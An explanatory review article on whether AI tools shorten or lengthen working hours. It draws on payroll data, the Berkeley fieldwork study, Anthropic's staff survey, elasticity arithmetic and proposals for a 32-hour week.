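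If people had instead gone home early, the average week would have shrunk by about eight minutes. The bureau publishes the average to the nearest tenth of an hour, or six minutes, so AI's whole effect would change the published figure by about one tenth. A small increase in part-time work would produce the same change.

Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. If AI shortened the working week by an hour for one in five employees and lengthened it by an hour for another one in five, the national average wouldn't change, even though 40% of employees would be working different hours.

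Comparing industries provides limited evidence. Lichtenberg wrote that Goldman Sachs' data show productivity accelerating in industries that use AI more. But those industries include information services and finance, which differ from restaurants and construction in many ways besides AI use. Faster productivity growth also doesn't show whether employees are working harder, since output per hour rises both when AI does more of the work and when people give up their breaks.

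Official hours also leave out unpaid work. The bureau's monthly payroll survey counts the hours that employers pay for, so the total doesn't rise when a salaried manager starts answering email at ten at night.

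## Observation and interviews inside companies

Payroll records can show that an employee's paid hours stayed the same, but not whether the employee spent lunch writing prompts or who asked for the extra work. Ranganathan and Ye (2026), two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked into such questions at a US technology company with about 200 employees. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work*, they concluded that AI tools had "consistently intensified" work there. Harvard Business Review published the article on 9 February, a month before ActivTrak's report.

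The study ran from April to December 2025. The researchers observed work in the office two days a week, for about 70 days in total, and held more than 40 interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. They also followed the company's internal communication channels. In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye said they had started without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI adds to work or reduces it. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

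Ranganathan and Ye say their research is in progress, and they don't appear to have published a full working paper as of early December 2026. In their article, they write about "many" or "some" workers without giving numbers, so readers can't tell how many people's work stayed the same or got lighter. They also give no figures on hours, although the magazine's summary includes the phrase "unsustainable hours". Interviewees had to compare their current work with what they remembered from before AI.

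### How the work grew

Product managers and designers at the company began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Other employees attempted work they would previously have outsourced, put off or avoided. AI filled gaps in their knowledge and gave them immediate feedback, so they depended less on colleagues. Workers described this as "just trying things", but their jobs gradually expanded. According to *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work*, they absorbed some work that might once have justified hiring someone.

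In 44 answers to the survey for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, technical staff at JetBrains also described work they had done in the past month only because they had a coding agent. About a third of the answers involved unfamiliar code or technology, and a quarter involved tasks they would otherwise have postponed or given to someone else. Only one person said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly.

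At the company the Berkeley researchers studied, work also spread into breaks. People wrote prompts at lunch, in meetings or while waiting for a file to load. Some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Ye told Counts that people also sent prompts in the evening when they had an idea. Typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working, and some people realised only later that their breaks had stopped being restful. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a clinical social worker who warned that people who work through their breaks also lose time with colleagues.

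Employees also kept several tasks going at once. They wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived old tasks because AI could handle them in the background. This gave them a sense of momentum, but they had to keep checking the results and switching between a growing number of open tasks. A developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) similarly left low-priority tasks running in the background while concentrating on more important ones.

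### How extra effort became expected

Ranganathan and Ye argue that expectations at the company rose because employees could see how much their colleagues were getting done. Nobody had to order people to do more. Suppose designers normally hand over a drawing of a new screen, but one of them uses AI to build a working version. The team likes it, so a second designer does the same, and after a few months the team sees a drawing as unfinished work.

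The researchers describe this as a cycle. AI speeds up some tasks, people come to expect that speed, and they rely on AI more to keep up. They then attempt a wider range of work, which makes their days fuller. Ye told Counts that "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance."

There is less evidence for the last step than for the others. Many workers said they felt more pressure than before they used AI, but the article doesn't describe a manager who raised a target or an employee who got a worse review for doing only their old job. Some software professionals in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) did describe changed expectations from their organizations and clients, while others reported no difficult experience with AI.

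At the software company with the doubling goal, He and colleagues found that output barely changed at first. It rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. The announcement prompted many developers to start, but the pattern still fits the Berkeley researchers' view that people can take on more work without a direct order.

### Who does the checking

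When designers and product managers write code, someone has to check that it works. At the company the Berkeley researchers studied, engineers spent more time reviewing and correcting colleagues' AI-assisted work. They also coached colleagues who were "vibe-coding" (describing what they want and letting AI write the code) and finished their incomplete pull requests. Much of this happened in Slack threads or quick conversations at desks, so it may not have appeared on anyone's task list.

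Senior people may do more than their share of the extra work AI creates. At JetBrains, 73% of team leads had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, compared with 50% of other respondents. Husler, in *'Invisible work' of AI falls disproportionately to middle managers, women*, reports a similar finding from two workshops run by a technology ethics lab at the University of Notre Dame and IBM in July 2026. But one of the workshops was for mid-level professionals responsible for introducing AI to their teams, who would be especially likely to notice the work this creates for people like them.

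AI can also save colleagues work by answering questions they would otherwise be asked. Rosenthal and Iqbal (2026), in *Beyond the Org Chart*, interviewed 24 people who worked on products at a large technology firm and heard that collaboration between peers had become smoother. They also warn that mentoring is at risk. If a junior developer asks AI ten questions instead of interrupting a senior colleague, but then submits twice as much code for that colleague to review, the senior developer could end up with more work or less, and none of these studies measured the net effect.

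### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 records of staff using its coding agent, Claude Code, in February and August. It published the results on 2 December (Anthropic, 2025).

Employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it. Examples included interactive dashboards, extra documentation and tests, and experiments that weren't worth the effort by hand. They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, so the new work made up roughly a sixth of everything they did:

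0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 0.16.

If people meant shares of their time, that would be a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. But they may have meant the number of tasks or the amount of code, and a dashboard that Claude builds in an hour might take the user only five minutes.

The 27% is also imprecise. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, respondents chose from five ranges, starting with 0–20% and 20–40%. If Anthropic used the middle of each range, the same answers would fit any true average from 17% to 37%. The question covered only work that *no one* would otherwise have done, so it leaves out one of the main changes in the Berkeley study. For example, a product manager who writes code that an engineer would otherwise have written has taken on a new task, but the 27% doesn't include it.

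In Anthropic's survey, respondents reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more on most kinds of task. A few spent much longer, some because they had to clean up Claude's code and others because Claude helped them persist with problems they would have given up on. The survey didn't cover total working hours, breaks or tiredness, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether people put the time they saved into more engineering, checking Claude's output or life outside work. The study therefore supports the claim that AI leads people to do additional work, but not that they work longer.

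Some interviewees asked colleagues for help much less. One sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. About half the interviewees said they collaborated with their teams as much as before.

Anthropic recruited about half of its respondents through posts in internal chat channels and the rest by messaging 207 people directly, of whom 31% replied. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded, so enthusiasts and people with strong complaints may be overrepresented. Answers weren't anonymous, and the first question asked for the respondent's name, so staff might have hesitated to say that their employer's main product wastes their time.

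Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results. Reporting a high share of work that only Claude made possible is good advertising. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covers a later Anthropic study, noted that the company benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary. To its credit, Anthropic did publish employees' worries about losing their skills and making themselves redundant.

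Working hours are harsher in later press reports. According to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long development pushes with more than 90 hours of work a week. These companies are racing each other to release new models, so their staff might work such hours even without AI tools.

### Exhausted and relieved developers

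Simon Willison, a software developer with 25 years of experience, recognised the Berkeley findings in his own work. In his blog post *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work*, Willison (2026) wrote that he often had two or three projects running in parallel. He got a lot done, but after an hour or two his mental energy for the day felt almost gone. He also knew people who were losing sleep because they couldn't resist "just one more prompt".

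By April, Willison was running four agents at once and was "wiped out" by 11 in the morning. But he also described a benefit in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026). He no longer needed long uninterrupted blocks of time to program, because he could give an agent two minutes of instructions and go back to something else. For someone who works this way, a fall in recorded focus time could be harmless, even if the day is more tiring overall.

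The developer who commented under Newport's post that AI had made the work easier without shortening the hours was more positive. They did less deep work because the job no longer required it, but they found that juggling agents, code and tests added "a certain stress".

Surveys suggest that agents often relieve developers and strain them at the same time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload. But half of all respondents reported a reduced workload and also rated at least five aspects of supervising agents as very or extremely demanding, most commonly understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. At JetBrains, 51% of technical staff who used agents said the tools lowered their mental load, while 31% said they raised it. These results don't fit the Berkeley article's claim that AI "consistently" intensifies work, although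 respondents may have been judging the effort each task takes rather than how many tasks they now do.

### What observation adds, and where it falls short

Suppose ActivTrak's software records a designer spending 40 minutes in a code editor at 8 p.m. The record doesn't show whether a manager asked for the code, whether the designer was enjoying an experiment, or whether an engineer had to fix the code the next morning. A researcher can find out by watching the team and talking to the designer and the engineer.

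Fieldwork can also help establish whether AI use came before the extra work. In ActivTrak's before-and-after comparison, a promotion could explain why someone's email grew around the time they started using AI. Employees at the company the Berkeley researchers studied said that AI made tasks seem possible and that they then took them on. This is useful evidence about cause, but people can misjudge why they are busy. Someone might attribute extra work to AI when they would have received it anyway because a colleague left.

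Newport cited Ranganathan's explanation, that AI makes extra tasks feel easy, as a possible reason activity rose in ActivTrak's data. It could well apply to some heavy users. But the average employee in ActivTrak's sample spent about three minutes a day in AI tools, which leaves little time for running several agents at once.

The company in the Berkeley study may also be unusual. Its employees could choose many of their own tasks, and designers apparently had enough access to the code to change it. A hospital nurse can't take over a pharmacist's duties even if AI makes them look easy, and a call-centre agent usually answers whichever call comes next. In the Danish survey, only a small minority of chatbot users said the tools had created new work for them. AI agents were less capable at the time of that survey, in late 2024, which may explain part of the difference. Repeating the Berkeley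 study in a hospital, a law firm and a government office would show how widely its findings apply.

### Proposed rules for using AI

Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies agree on an "AI practice", a set of norms for how to use AI and when to stop. They make three suggestions:

- **Pauses.** Before a major decision, a team would have to raise one counterargument and explain how the decision serves the organization's goals.
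- **Sequencing.** Teams would batch non-urgent notifications and protect periods of focus, so that people don't react to every AI result as soon as it appears.
- **Time with other people.** Short check-ins and discussions would interrupt long stretches alone with AI and expose people to more than one point of view.

The researchers don't report that the company tried any of this, and no direct test appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The closest experiment concerns a different kind of rule. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) studied 388 employees at a large US retailer who all had the same AI tool. A protocol requiring pairs of employees to use AI together was associated with lower-quality documents than letting them use it as they liked. The experiment didn't test pauses or batched notifications, but its result is a reason to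 try out sensible-sounding rules before imposing them on everyone.

The suggestions address some problems better than others. Batching notifications could reduce constant switching, but it wouldn't reduce the number of pull requests waiting for an engineer. To shorten that queue, a company might need to limit who can submit code or give engineers time to review and coach. An employer could test either approach by introducing it in randomly chosen teams first, then comparing their evening work, errors and fatigue with those of the other teams.

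## Why time saved by AI may or may not become free time

Some technology executives expect AI to shorten the working week. Burleigh reported that Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, told The New York Times in 2025 that "every company will support three days, four days a week". *'I hate working 5 days'* (Fore, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Yuan was predicting a three-day week within about five years, because AI agents would answer people's email and attend meetings for them. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, expects work to become optional within 10 to 15 years, "like playing sports or a video game".

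Thomson Reuters, which sells software and information to lawyers and accountants, surveyed 2,275 professionals and made a more modest forecast that AI would save them five hours a week, or 240 hours a year (Croft, 2025, *AI to free up 240 hours per year for lawyers, report says*).

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, expects AI to make people busier. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Will Actually Make Us Busier in the Future* quotes his explanation: "I'm always waiting for work to get done because I've got more ideas." In the same interview, he said he was also hopeful about four-day weeks. Zoom and Nvidia both sell AI products, so neither man is a neutral forecaster.

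### Three different promises

Thomson Reuters predicted that tasks would take less time. Yuan and Musk promise fewer hours of work, but that will happen only if other tasks don't fill the time saved. A third promise is that people will use the same hours better. For example, a lawyer might spend less time reviewing contracts and more time advising clients.

Altemus compared the Thomson Reuters forecast with ActivTrak's finding that most AI users spend less than 1% of their hours in AI tools. That is about 20 minutes a week, so each minute with AI would have to save 15 minutes of other work to reach the forecast five hours. The comparison gives reason to be cautious about so large a forecast, although ActivTrak measured the time people spent using AI rather than the time it saved them.

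### When faster work creates more work

If a task gets quicker, and therefore cheaper, people may ask for more of it. Economists call the strength of this response **elasticity**. Let *e* be the percentage rise in the number of tasks people request when the time per task falls by 1%. If AI cuts the time per task by 20%, the number of tasks becomes 0.8^(−*e*) times the old number, and

total time = 0.8 × 0.8^(−*e*) = 0.8^(1−*e*) of the old total.

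| Elasticity (*e*) | Tasks requested | Total time | A 40-hour week becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 32 h |
| 0.5 | 112% | 89% | 35 h 47 min |
| 1 | 125% | 100% | 40 h |
| 1.5 | 140% | 112% | 44 h 43 min |

A four-day week therefore requires a 20% time saving across all of a person's work and no growth in demand. If *e* is above 1, working faster makes the week longer.

Elasticity varies by job. A payroll clerk pays the same 300 employees each month however fast the software is, so *e* is close to zero. A software company usually has a long list of features it wants to build. At the company that told its developers to double their output, pull requests per active day rose by almost 80% and active days by 8%, which fits an *e* of about 1.1. But management set that target, so the figure doesn't show how much more software customers wanted.

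Jiang and colleagues, who studied time diaries, compare AI with the steam engine. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons predicted that more efficient engines would increase the demand for coal. In the diaries, people worked longer in occupations where AI mainly helps workers than in those where it mainly replaces them. If occupations are ranked from most replaced to most helped, people in one three-quarters of the way up worked 2.8 hours a week more than people in one a quarter of the way up.

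But labour differs from coal because an employer with more work can hire someone instead of keeping its staff late. Huang's own example is radiology. Coacci (2025) reports in *Nvidia CEO says AI will actually make everyone a lot busier* that Huang said AI let radiologists read more scans and that this led to more jobs. If he is right, the total time spent on scans may have risen while each radiologist's week stayed the same. The formula above gives the total time for everyone who does the task, so it can't predict one person's hours.

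### Rising expectations

If an employee finishes a report in one day that usually takes two, their manager may allow only one day for the next. The employee then gains a free day only on the first report. Gil quotes ActivTrak's Gabriela Mauch, who described this attitude to Bloomberg as "if we get some, we want more".

British employers have started to consider AI use in staff appraisals. *AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, 2026) reports that in a November study by monday.com, which sells work-management software, 87% of directors said they considered employees' AI prompting when assessing them, and 43% said AI had shortened the working day. Such assessments give employees a reason to show how fast they have become, even if their targets stay the same.

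People can more easily keep the time they save if their manager doesn't know about it. Jiang and colleagues tested whether monitoring affected working hours in 65 occupations that people could do remotely. After 2020, when many employers began supervising staff at home, employees in occupations more exposed to AI monitoring worked longer, with a gap of 2.2 hours a week between the same two points in the ranking. There was no clear increase among the self-employed, who have no employer to monitor them.

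This fits the idea that employers fill the spare time they can see. However, the researchers knew how suitable each occupation was for monitoring, but not whether anyone was monitoring the respondents. The pandemic also changed these jobs in many other ways. Only about a tenth of the respondents were self-employed, too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Other people's time

AI can write a message in seconds, but every recipient still has to read it. If AI saves a project manager 15 minutes on a weekly update but adds a minute of reading for each recipient, the team saves no time overall once 15 people read it.

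*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on AI at work has mostly studied the person using the tool and neglected the person who receives the result. It cites a survey of US desk workers in which 38% had received "workslop", or poor AI-generated work, which took up an estimated 3.4 hours of their time a month. Fortune (2025) reported a similar share, 40%, in a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, which estimated that each piece took up nearly two hours.

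A rough calculation suggests that workslop cancels only part of the time AI saves. Recipients lose 3.4 hours a month to it, which averages to about 18 minutes a week across everyone surveyed, including the 62% who hadn't received any. Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saves 2.2% of all US work hours, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. The two surveys cover different workers, and both rely on people's guesses. The 18 minutes also leave out time spent on good messages that nobody would have written without AI.

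Senders may not notice the problem, because readers often don't know that AI was involved. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which people who disclosed using AI lost some of their colleagues' trust, which discourages disclosure. Researchers detected no harm to coworkers in the Copilot trial, but few of those coworkers were in teams where most people had the tool.

### Who decides what happens to the hour

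Suppose AI saves one hour of work a day for a hotel receptionist who earns $20 an hour. The hotel could give her other duties, shorten her shift and pay her $20 less a day, or let her leave early on full pay. Yuan's prediction sounds attractive because people imagine the third option, which benefits the hotel least.

Workers in *AI in the Workplace* (2026), a small interview study, distinguished between saving time with AI and gaining free time. One service worker expected shorter hours to mean lower wages. An IT worker thought hours would change only if people were "supposed to do the same amount of work" as before. Five healthcare workers expected to work fewer hours, while three expected their hours to stay the same but feel less strenuous.

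A law firm that bills by the hour has a particular reason to fill the time AI saves with more work. If a lawyer finishes a client's work in five fewer hours, the firm loses five hours of fees unless she finds something else to bill. Other businesses have a simpler reason to fill the time. In *AI will not give you Fridays off*, Schawbel (2026) reports that Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, argues that companies can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours.

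Jiang and colleagues argue that workers' bargaining power could affect their hours. Higher productivity makes each hour of work more valuable, which encourages longer hours. But workers who receive a good share of the gains can also afford to work less. If competition forces the employer to pass the gains on to customers, or if workers have few other employers to choose from, workers keep little of the gains and their hours rise.

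Their results partly support this. Where employers had the most trouble keeping staff, the increase in hours linked to AI was 2.9 hours a week smaller, about the size of the average increase. On another measure, how many employers compete for the same workers, the difference was only 45 minutes a week and the evidence was weaker.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that hours grew by about 12 minutes a week in occupations whose exposure to AI increased more. This growth came from changes in who held the jobs and from a smaller share of part-time positions, not from individual workers working longer. The same changes could explain some of the increase in hours that Jiang and colleagues found, because their diaries cover each person only once.

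### What would confirm each explanation

The four explanations predict different patterns, which an employer could look for in its own records.

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it | Pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More demand | Customers order more once the work gets faster, and self-employed people get busier too | Backlogs shrink and people run out of work |
| Higher expectations | Hours fall after people adopt AI, then climb back when managers raise targets or shorten deadlines | Targets rise but hours stay down |
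| Other people's time | People without AI spend more time reading and checking as their colleagues adopt it | Their reading and checking time stays the same, however many colleagues use AI |
| Bargaining power | With the same tool and the same savings, hours fall most where staff are hard to replace or have a contract that protects their time | Hours change by the same amount whatever people's contracts or alternatives |

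ActivTrak's before-and-after figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because they leave out non-users, orders and targets.

### Household appliances and email

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in her 1983 book *More Work for Mother* that washing machines and other appliances made housework less exhausting without giving American housewives much more free time. Families came to expect cleaner clothes and homes. Housewives also took over work that servants, commercial laundries or other family members used to do.

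Both changes resemble what the Berkeley researchers saw, where extra effort became the norm and employees took on work they might once have outsourced. The parallel is weaker on who controls the saved time, because a company can cut a worker's hours or eliminate the job, whereas a housewife who finished early had no employer who could do so. Time saved at work can therefore lead to unemployment as well as more work.

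Newport prefers to compare AI with email. Sending an email was easier than using a fax machine or leaving a voicemail, so people sent far more messages and spent their days going back and forth. He sees a similar pattern with office computers, mobile devices and video calls, and suspects that people now go back and forth with chatbots in the same way, producing drafts that are often too sloppy to use.

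Email is a good parallel for AI-written messages, which take the sender little effort and the reader as much as ever. The parallel is weaker when AI is used to read messages or answer questions. Copilot can summarise a long thread, which email couldn't, and people offered it in the randomised trial spent less time on email. Asking a chatbot a question also doesn't interrupt a colleague. Newport's account is more useful as a warning than as a forecast, because it is based on a pattern he has observed over years of studying office technology rather than on measured hours.

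### The case for more free time

Working hours have fallen much lower as productivity has risen. Many Americans worked more than 70 hours a week in the early 19th century, according to a release from Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*. By 1940 the legal standard was 40 hours. Higher productivity made shorter hours affordable, and workers' strikes and laws passed by Congress helped bring them about.

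Working hours have fallen more slowly since then. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work 15 hours a week. Schawbel notes that Americans averaged 38 hours in 1950 and average 34 now. That drop may overstate the change for full-time staff, because the average includes part-timers. Sanders's office puts the average full-time week in 2024 at almost 43 hours.

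According to the same release, American workers are more than five times as productive as in the 1940s. At that level of productivity, someone could produce the output of a 38-hour week from 1950 in under eight hours. Weekly hours could have fallen by about 30, but they fell by four. People took the rest of the gain as more goods and services, though not in equal shares. If they divided the time saved by AI in the same way, a user who saves 2 hours 15 minutes a week would work about 18 minutes less.

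#### Time that people take quietly

Some of the time AI saves may never appear in official hours because people use it for breaks during the workday. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a Bank of Korea survey of 5,512 Korean workers, found that recent AI users had cut their working time by 3.8%. Saving time had almost no correlation with producing more (0.008). The paper concludes that people mainly took the savings as breaks and idle time at work. Those who saved more time also reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even when their output hadn't changed.

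This is the best evidence against the idea that extra work always fills the time AI saves, but the figures don't show how people used all of that time. Time off during the workday rose by 1.3 percentage points. If people had stayed at work as long as before and spent all the saved time resting, it would have risen by about three. The near-zero correlation could also be partly due to inaccurate answers, since people had to estimate both their time savings and their output. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, which is odd if AI was helping them.

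#### AI that does the whole task

The elasticity example assumes that a person still does most of each task. If an AI agent instead handled an hour-long job and left the person three minutes of checking, demand would have to grow 20-fold to fill the hour again. Yuan's prediction depends on this kind of automation, in which agents deal with email without the user. But most studies so far cover tools that help people work faster.

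Jiang and colleagues' model also predicts shorter hours where AI replaces labour. Samothrakis (2018), in *Viewpoint*, similarly argued that intelligent machines would increase working hours until they could replace people entirely at no greater cost. But neither argument guarantees a shorter week for everyone. An employer that needs a fifth less labour could give five people a four-day week, or save a salary by keeping only four of them on five days.

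### Proposals for a 32-hour week

Senator Sanders and Representative Mark Takano announced on 8 September 2026 that they were reintroducing the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, partly so that workers would share in the gains from AI. Takano first introduced the bill in 2021. It would lower the standard week from 40 hours to 32 for employees who qualify for overtime, according to a release from his office, *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026). Several large unions support it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

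The bill would make weeks longer than 32 hours more expensive for employers, but it wouldn't ban them. Someone who earns $25 an hour makes $1,000 for 40 hours. With overtime at one and a half times the normal rate after 32 hours, the same week would cost the employer $1,100. Sanders also promises no loss of weekly pay. If the employee earned $1,000 for 32 hours, the hourly rate would be $31.25 and a 40-hour week would cost $1,375.

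The law would therefore strengthen workers' bargaining power, giving employers a reason to let them keep the time AI saves or pay them more for giving it up. It wouldn't create the time savings, and eight hours is more than three times what the average AI user reports saving in a week.

Many office workers would also fall outside it, because salaried managers and professionals are often exempt from overtime. Only 8% of full-time salaried workers qualify for overtime pay because of their salary alone, compared with nearly 63% in 1975, according to Mark Takano's office (*Takano, Adams, Sanders Reintroduce Restoring Overtime Pay Act*, 2026). Others can qualify because of the work they do, but many of the analysts and engineers in studies of AI probably wouldn't.

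#### Trials of shorter weeks

Schawbel describes a six-month trial, coordinated by the nonprofit 4 Day Week Global, in which more than 900 workers at 33 companies worked 80% of their usual hours for full pay. Self-reported burnout fell, 97% of the workers wanted to continue, and no company planned to go back to its old hours. Microsoft Japan capped meetings at 30 minutes and five people during its own trial of a four-day week, and productivity reportedly rose by 40%.

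The companies in the larger trial chose to take part, so they may have had more time to spare than most. The trial also ended before AI tools were common at work. Some of the slack in office jobs predates AI. In a 2018 survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries, led by Schawbel, 45% thought they could finish their work in five uninterrupted hours a day, yet many were working more than 40 hours a week. If they were right, they could already have done their work in a shorter week, but they weren't given one.

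The companies in these trials cut hours first and then had to find ways to fit the work into them, which left little room for new tasks. Fore reports that OpenAI has proposed something similar for AI: governments would encourage 32-hour pilots with no loss of pay that "hold output and service levels constant", then turn the hours saved into a shorter week or paid time off. In the elasticity example, holding output constant sets *e* to zero.

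No published trial appears to have tested whether AI makes a shorter week easier to achieve, as of early December 2026. A company could test this by randomly assigning teams to one of four arrangements: AI with a 32-hour week, AI with the usual hours, a 32-hour week without AI, or neither. If the teams with AI kept up their output in 32 hours and the teams without it fell behind, AI would have made the shorter week possible, whereas if both kept up, the teams would not have needed AI to work fewer hours.
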